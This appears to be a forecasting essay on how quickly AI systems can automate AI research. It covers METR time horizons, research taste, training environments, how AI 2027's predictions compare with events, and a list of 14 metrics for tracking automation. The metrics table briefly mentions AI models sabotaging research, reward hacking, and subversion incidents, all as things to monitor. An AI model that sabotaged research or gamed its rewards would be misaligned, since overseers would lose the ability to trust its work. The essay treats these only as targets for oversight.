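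Choosing research directions involves two abilities with different prospects. The first is picking the better of two given ideas, which a developer can grade using old results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says earlier research found that AI systems could predict which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes better than human experts could. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts in research taste on verifiable tasks. The second ability is coming up with a direction worth pursuing. There is no good way to grade this, and Greenblatt thinks research taste doesn't yet carry over well between fields.

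METR's test of evaluation design is the closest public measure of this harder ability, although designing an evaluation is only one kind of research. A reasonable forecast, at 70% probability, is that until June 30, 2027, METR's staff, or similar experts who don't know which designs come from a model, will find fewer than one in five of the best public model's designs useful. A single round in which they find a fifth or more useful would prove the forecast wrong.

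Building financial models, one of the skills Patel mentioned in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is a test case from outside AI research. A program can check that the balance sheet balances and compare cells with a reference copy, but only an analyst can judge whether the assumed sales growth is sensible.

Suppose an evaluator asks the best public model to build a spreadsheet for each of 20 companies from the company's filings and a one-page brief, then mixes these with spreadsheets by human analysts. There is about a 70% chance that by December 31, 2027, analysts who don't know who made each spreadsheet will accept at least 14 of the model's 20 without corrections. The human spreadsheets provide a baseline, since analysts might reject many of those too. If this forecast comes true and models still can't design useful evaluations, AI research as a whole won't have come first.

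The five questions have less favourable answers for other office work. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for a wedding with 100. She scored these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), judging the outcome for the party unclear and the wedding far off. A real rollout takes weeks because caterers and guests reply at their own pace, so a developer would have to simulate them. Progress in mathematics, which has the best graders, was clearly ahead of her forecasts. This pattern supports using the five questions to predict capabilities, but she scored only ten forecasts and had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify.

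### What trend extrapolation adds

A forecaster extrapolates a trend by plotting past scores and extending the line. Unlike the five questions, this method gives a date, but only for abilities that people have measured for years.

The method has done fairly well on time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that they were doubling about every 3.5 months. It forecast that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their own estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The forecast slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

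People can also revise a forecast too far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Clark reported that Cotra considered 100 hours a reasonable expectation. The best public models reached about 27 hours on METR's new tasks in November, so her original forecast was close, though the new tasks may be harder than those she had in mind. At the current rate, models would take another seven months to reach 100 hours.

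A trend measured on one kind of task can also give the wrong date for when AI will be able to do another. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and need few new ideas, to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By spring 2026 he thought they were about 20 times as long. At one doubling every 3.5 months, a factor of four equals seven months of progress and a factor of 20 equals about 15. A forecaster can use the five questions to judge whether an ability is likely to arrive earlier or later than the measured trend predicts.

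### Greenblatt's argument that better environments are already in the trend

In the essay that includes his cost estimate, Greenblatt expected further improvements in training environments to keep AI progress on trend, not push it above trend, because he thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. He disagreed with people who, in 2025, expected a leap in capabilities as soon as developers replaced their crude environments with good ones.

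Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, and better environments account for five of them. If environments improve as much next year, the index rises by 15 points again, and if they stop improving, it rises by only ten. Environments speed up progress only if they improve more than they did this year. The people who do that extra work have to come from other projects. If those projects would have added four points and the extra environments add six, the net gain is two points.

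Greenblatt considered whether AI systems would soon build good environments themselves. He expected their help to grow gradually, and guessed that models would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to do most of the work alone, perhaps three years later. He also allowed for breakthroughs that depart from the trend, and counted about two in 20 years, large-scale deep learning and perhaps generative pretraining. If such breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%.

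Progress has since been faster than he expected. In 2025 he extended the trend to predict that in three years models would complete half of month-long tasks that are easy to check. By March 2026 he thought that public models, with a good setup, had probably reached that level on tasks needing few new ideas. He roughly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

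At Anthropic, METR's main measure rose about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). So steady progress was a poor forecast, at least for that company. But Greenblatt's argument was about the cause of a jump, and faster progress alone doesn't show that environments caused it. METR credits most of the speedup to AI's help with research, but better environments could be part of that help.

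Greenblatt's reasons for expecting fast progress in 2026 also had little to do with environments, and included larger pretraining runs, better software around the models and more help from AI in research. He concluded, though, that reinforcement learning works better than he had thought. His argument is still a good reason not to add a jump for "better environments" to a trend that already includes them, but it gives less reason to expect progress to stay at a constant speed, because AI can now help improve environments and everything else at once.

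### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario built on research-first training. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, tries to outpace its rivals by concentrating on models that can speed up AI research. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research", which a footnote partly credits to the company's deliberate focus on those skills. Most of the outcomes in this table come from the forecasters' own assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

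| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| The best model is great at helping with AI research | Late 2025 | It helped a lot with coding but less with other parts |
| AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | Behind schedule at the end of 2025 |
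| Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top experts at research engineering, with better taste than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists | January 2027 | By late 2026, strong on well-specified engineering, with mixed results on taste |

In February 2026 the group judged that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August it put the figure at 70 to 90%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because it had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were lower than predicted. A separate scorecard from April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The 27 make up 51% of all the predictions and 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict.

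After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x, which put this part of the *AI 2027* scenario five months ahead of schedule. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up algorithmic work by 1.9x at the end of 2026. It attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would have sped up by only about 1.45x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if developers don't deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

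The scenario was right that coding would lead and that companies would aim at AI research. This isn't good evidence that coding led because companies had that aim, since anyone who expected models to improve fastest at checkable work would also have predicted rapid gains in coding. The group's forecasting model doesn't separate these causes either, because it assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms and doesn't represent environments separately. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the forecasts a bit later.

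### Clark's forecast for 2028

In his May 2026 essay, Clark gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks AI advances mostly through unglamorous engineering, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, models could automate most of the work without having radical ideas.

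His evidence comes mainly from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where a model fine-tunes small language models, the best systems scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. These tests all have graders, so they provide little evidence about the parts of research that lack one.

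Clark doubted an earlier date mainly because AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. He described a project in which mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. After the mathematical results of autumn 2026, his doubt looks weaker for problems with a checkable answer, but it still applies to deciding which problems are worth solving.

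It is too early to score the forecast. Clark also expected that, within a year or two, a model below the frontier would train its successor from start to finish as a proof of concept. That would be a useful early test, provided the developer disclosed how much people had helped.

### Fourteen ways to track automated research

Benchmarks can't show how far a company has automated its research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics that cover this, the speed of AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table includes their view of how easily companies could collect each metric.

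| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers and picking ideas | High |
| 2. Comparisons with people | Results for AI alone, people alone and both together | Moderate |
| 3. Tests of oversight | How often monitoring catches a model told to sabotage research | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | How prone models are to sabotage, reward hacking and similar behaviour | High |
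| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | High |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including checking AI's work | Moderate |
| 9. Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, by level of human review | Low to moderate |
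| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Low to moderate |
| 11. Headcount | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| 12. Use of computing | How the company divides its chips between activities | Relatively straightforward |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Relatively straightforward |
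| 14. Permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | Among the easiest to start with |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. Headcount could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while they do the work AI can't. Surveys miss tasks that researchers no longer think of as part of their job. Combinations of metrics reveal more. For example, if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rose, there would be good reason to worry.

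Some of the most useful figures are commercially sensitive, so the proposal is for governments to collect data confidentially on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing and capital share. They might publish only industry totals. Outsiders could begin with public estimates of headcount and computing.

The record of high-stakes decisions would be the most useful for the forecast about research directions. If a company's models regularly proposed the experiments it chose to fund, the company would have evidence of their research judgment before any public test provided it. None of the 14 metrics directly records which environments a company trains its models on, so forecasters would still have to guess from job advertisements unless the computing figures broke down training by type of task.
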